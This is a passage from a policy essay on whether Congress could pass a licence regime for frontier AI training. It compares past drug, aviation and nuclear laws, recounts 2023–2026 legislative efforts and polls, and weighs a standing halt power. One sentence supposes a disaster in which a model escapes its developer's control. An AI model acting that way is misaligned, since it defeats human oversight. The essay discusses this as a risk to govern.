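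Congress also strengthened air safety law after fatal accidents. The federal government had certified pilots and aircraft since 1926, but it divided control of the airspace between civilian and military authorities. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Congress paid for more radar but left the division largely in place. Military jets hit two more airliners in April and May 1958, and 61 people died. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the May collision, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act three months later.

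In both medicine and aviation, Congress passed a limited law first and strengthened it after a disaster, though three industries are a small sample and nobody can count the regimes that lawmakers tried and failed to build. Even a limited law could be worth having. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide, had no power to demand proof that the drug worked. But she kept it off the American market for about 18 months by asking the manufacturer for more safety evidence, and each request restarted the 60-day review period.

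### From Altman's testimony to the order of June 2026

In 2023 it seemed that AI might get a licensing regime early. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and take licences away from companies that broke safety rules. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that called for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

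Licensing then had the support of the best-known AI company and a senator from each party, but Congress never voted on it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, held nine closed forums on AI instead. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, think the secrecy helped defeat later bills because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. They had asked Schumer to hold open hearings, so they are defending their own advice. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The forums led to a roadmap in May 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

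Industry support also faded. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. That August, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to back candidates who favoured light regulation.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 explicitly ruled out licensing. He had called off an earlier signing because he thought the draft was too burdensome. That draft asked companies to give the government up to 90 days of early access to their models, and the version he signed asks for 30. David Sacks told reporters that the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. Officials use a classified process to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to be covered.

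Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought the order was setting up what a licensing regime would need, despite its disclaimer. His colleague Samuel Hammond worried less about that and welcomed the order, but wanted a civilian agency to do the testing.

The disclaimer has little legal force. It doesn't bind Congress, and it didn't prevent the June letter to Anthropic. It is a bigger obstacle politically, because signing a licensing bill would require Trump to reverse a position in his own order.

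### What sponsors pay with

Relief from state laws is the obvious thing to offer AI companies in return for a federal law. Two days after Trump's order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including parts of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

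The offer lost the sponsors some natural allies. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill had died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

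The sponsors did not fully win over the industry either, even though the draft did not require a licence to train. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, broadly supported the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, while noting opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

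The concession has since shrunk twice. The FRONTIER Act limited the override to three subjects, and Trahan's November revision would spare stricter state laws even on those subjects. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Trahan has gained support from the states, but she may now go ahead without Obernolte, the Republican whose name made the bill bipartisan, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

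This kind of bargain could leave nobody able to license training if Congress bars the states from doing so and a later administration deliberately understaffs the federal regulator. Funding is a problem even without such interference. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, roughly a tenth of what the NRC spends, and the centre's powers would have ended after those three years.

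### After the elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The table shows how many Republican votes a licensing bill would need in the unlikely case that every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
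|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators to support the bill looks possible. Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Finding the eleven needed to override a veto would be much harder, so in practice the bill needs the President's signature.

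Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain, but he will sign limits on the industry if they come with something he wants. On 3 December he signed a bill that speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply. Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* calls it a rare case of him working with Democrats. A training licence would restrict the companies far more than an electricity rule, and it is hard to see what Democrats could offer him in exchange.

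Democrats also disagree about who should write an AI bill. Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) asked both candidates for Senate leader for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggested a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days and backed a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost to Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position on the committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel because it would take work away from them. A licensing law would be especially vulnerable to such disputes because it touches commerce, national security, energy and the courts.

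Van Hollen's plan, as IBTimes UK describes it, required independent evaluations of leading developers but no licence. Senator Sanders, whose bill would require charters, is expected to chair a committee, but it covers health, education, labour and pensions. Some newly elected members have more ambitious ideas. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, and Representative-elect William Lawrence campaigned for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring.

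Licensing would be slow even if Trump signed the bill. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. If it passed a licensing law within 100 days and the regulator then needed 18 months to get ready, the regulator could first suspend a training run in October 2028. If Trump vetoed the bill and his successor signed it on taking office in January 2029, the date would be July 2030.

### Do voters want licensing?

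In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and data centres may explain most of the answer. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centre construction, including an outright ban in Ohio. In August, the same researchers asked 1,000 adults why they opposed data centres. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28 per cent, while 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the companies behind it. A member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters with a law about water and electricity bills.

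Many Americans do worry about AI itself. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. About eight in ten Americans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

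Support for regulation in general is therefore strong, but pollsters have rarely asked about licensing. The closest question comes from an older survey by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter rules. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73 per cent chose a combination of mandatory safety measures and approval from a government board before deployment. Only 7 per cent preferred no regulation of developers. Because the question combined the two measures, the result doesn't show how many people wanted the board. The question also concerned deployment, and most respondents had probably never considered whether the government should control training.

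In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 66 per cent preferred required safety standards and 21 per cent preferred an outright ban on more powerful systems. When the only alternative was no regulation, a temporary ban won by 63 per cent to 17. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* interprets these answers as a rejection of the unregulated option. They also suggest that voters would accept a pause but prefer rules, which is encouraging for a licensing regime whose regulator rarely needs to order a halt. Forced choices can exaggerate support, though, because respondents hear nothing about costs or China.

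### Would licensing do to AI what it did to nuclear power?

Opponents of AI licensing often point to the decline in American reactor construction. On 3 December Trump signed a law that, among other things, revises nuclear licensing, and he said at the signing that China had opened 11 nuclear plants in the past four years and the United States only one. Congress is thus changing the rules for reactors while some of its members propose similar rules for AI.

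Licensing made some plants more expensive. After a serious fire at an Alabama plant in 1975, and again after Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new safety requirements on reactors already under construction, and workers had to redo finished work. The worst case is the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion and never sold electricity commercially, mainly because the state and county governments refused to take part in the evacuation plan that federal rules required.

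But much of the nuclear industry's decline had other causes. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made long projects very expensive. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered in the five years after 1973, many of them before Three Mile Island. In 2020, a team led by Jessika Trancik at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, explained most of the increase in American reactor costs in the 1970s and 1980s. The team linked safety requirements to about a third of the rise since 1976 in the direct costs of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor. Critics can reply that regulation also creates work for engineers and supervisors, so its true share of the increase may be higher.

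France and South Korea both license reactors and built large fleets anyway, which suggests that how a country regulates matters more than whether it does. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. It gives no figures, and nuclear power is the weakest of the three examples, but air travel has grown enormously under licensing. The evidence on drugs is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new medicines each year, while his critics pointed out that the decline had started earlier.

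Slow licensing decisions are a greater risk for AI developers than they were for utilities, whose reactors take years to build and can run for decades. A 30-day review would add a third to the length of a three-month training run, and a leading model may be ahead of its rivals for only a few months. Short deadlines and more staff could reduce the delay.

Regulatory uncertainty is hard to remove from a licensing regime. Nuclear plant builders suffered when rules changed during construction, and a clause that lets a regulator suspend an AI company that has broken no rule creates the same kind of risk. Congress could reassure investors by promising that the rules in force at the start of a training run would apply until it finished, but that promise would prevent the regulator from halting a run midway when the company has complied with those rules.

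### Paying now or in the crisis

A President who waits for an emergency can hope that a frightened public will support him. The drug and aviation laws show how quickly opposition can collapse after a disaster. But even the Federal Aviation Act, which Congress passed very quickly, took three months from the final collision. The Monday run has six weeks left, so a new law would probably come in time only for the next one. If the disaster was a model escaping its developer's control, the government might not get another chance.

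Waiting could also make a licensing law harder to pass. The Common Dreams article cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. The company would therefore have to pay more than $400 billion even if the government stopped its training. Once it sells shares to the public, pension funds and ordinary investors will also lose money from a halt. The article therefore calls on Congress to require frontier developers to hold a licence before they go public.

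Acting early gives opponents time to weaken a regime before anyone needs it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relied mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version had lost many safety and testing requirements. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (Levy, 2026) reports that lawmakers in other states whose wider bills failed have returned with narrower ones.

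A weak licensing law could still be worth passing if it gave the government trained inspectors and some power to delay a training run. Frances Kelsey needed little more than that to keep thalidomide off the US market. But the law would be a bad trade if Congress had to override state laws or close off the emergency statutes to pass it, because the government could then have fewer ways to stop a dangerous run than it has today.

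### Is a standing halt power cheaper to pass?

A standing halt power would almost certainly be easier to pass than a licensing regime. It would put very little burden on a careful company until the government found a danger, and Congress could give the power to an existing department, which would need fewer inspectors than licensing would.

The coalition behind it is already broader. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and the AI Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each. Anthropic has drafted its own, narrower version. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Republican voters appear to agree. In ARI's *AI Models Republican Voter Survey topline* (2026), 81 per cent thought the government should be able to delay the release of a system that security experts considered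 a serious cyber or biological threat, and 8 per cent disagreed. ARI, which is Carson's group, campaigns for AI rules, but the margin is too large for the survey's wording to explain all of it.

Emergency powers are politically easier to pass than licensing partly because the versions proposed so far leave out what the Monday order requires, a power to halt every run at once, including those of blameless companies. The survey question concerned the release of a dangerous model, and the FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to find a danger in each model he stops. If the Act's sponsors added the broader power, they would face many of the objections that licensing faces. Investors would have the same reason to worry about uncertainty, and companies would probably demand larger concessions on state law. The power would still need a smaller agency than licensing and no permits, so it would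 probably remain easier to pass, but the bill might not keep its 11 co-sponsors from both parties.
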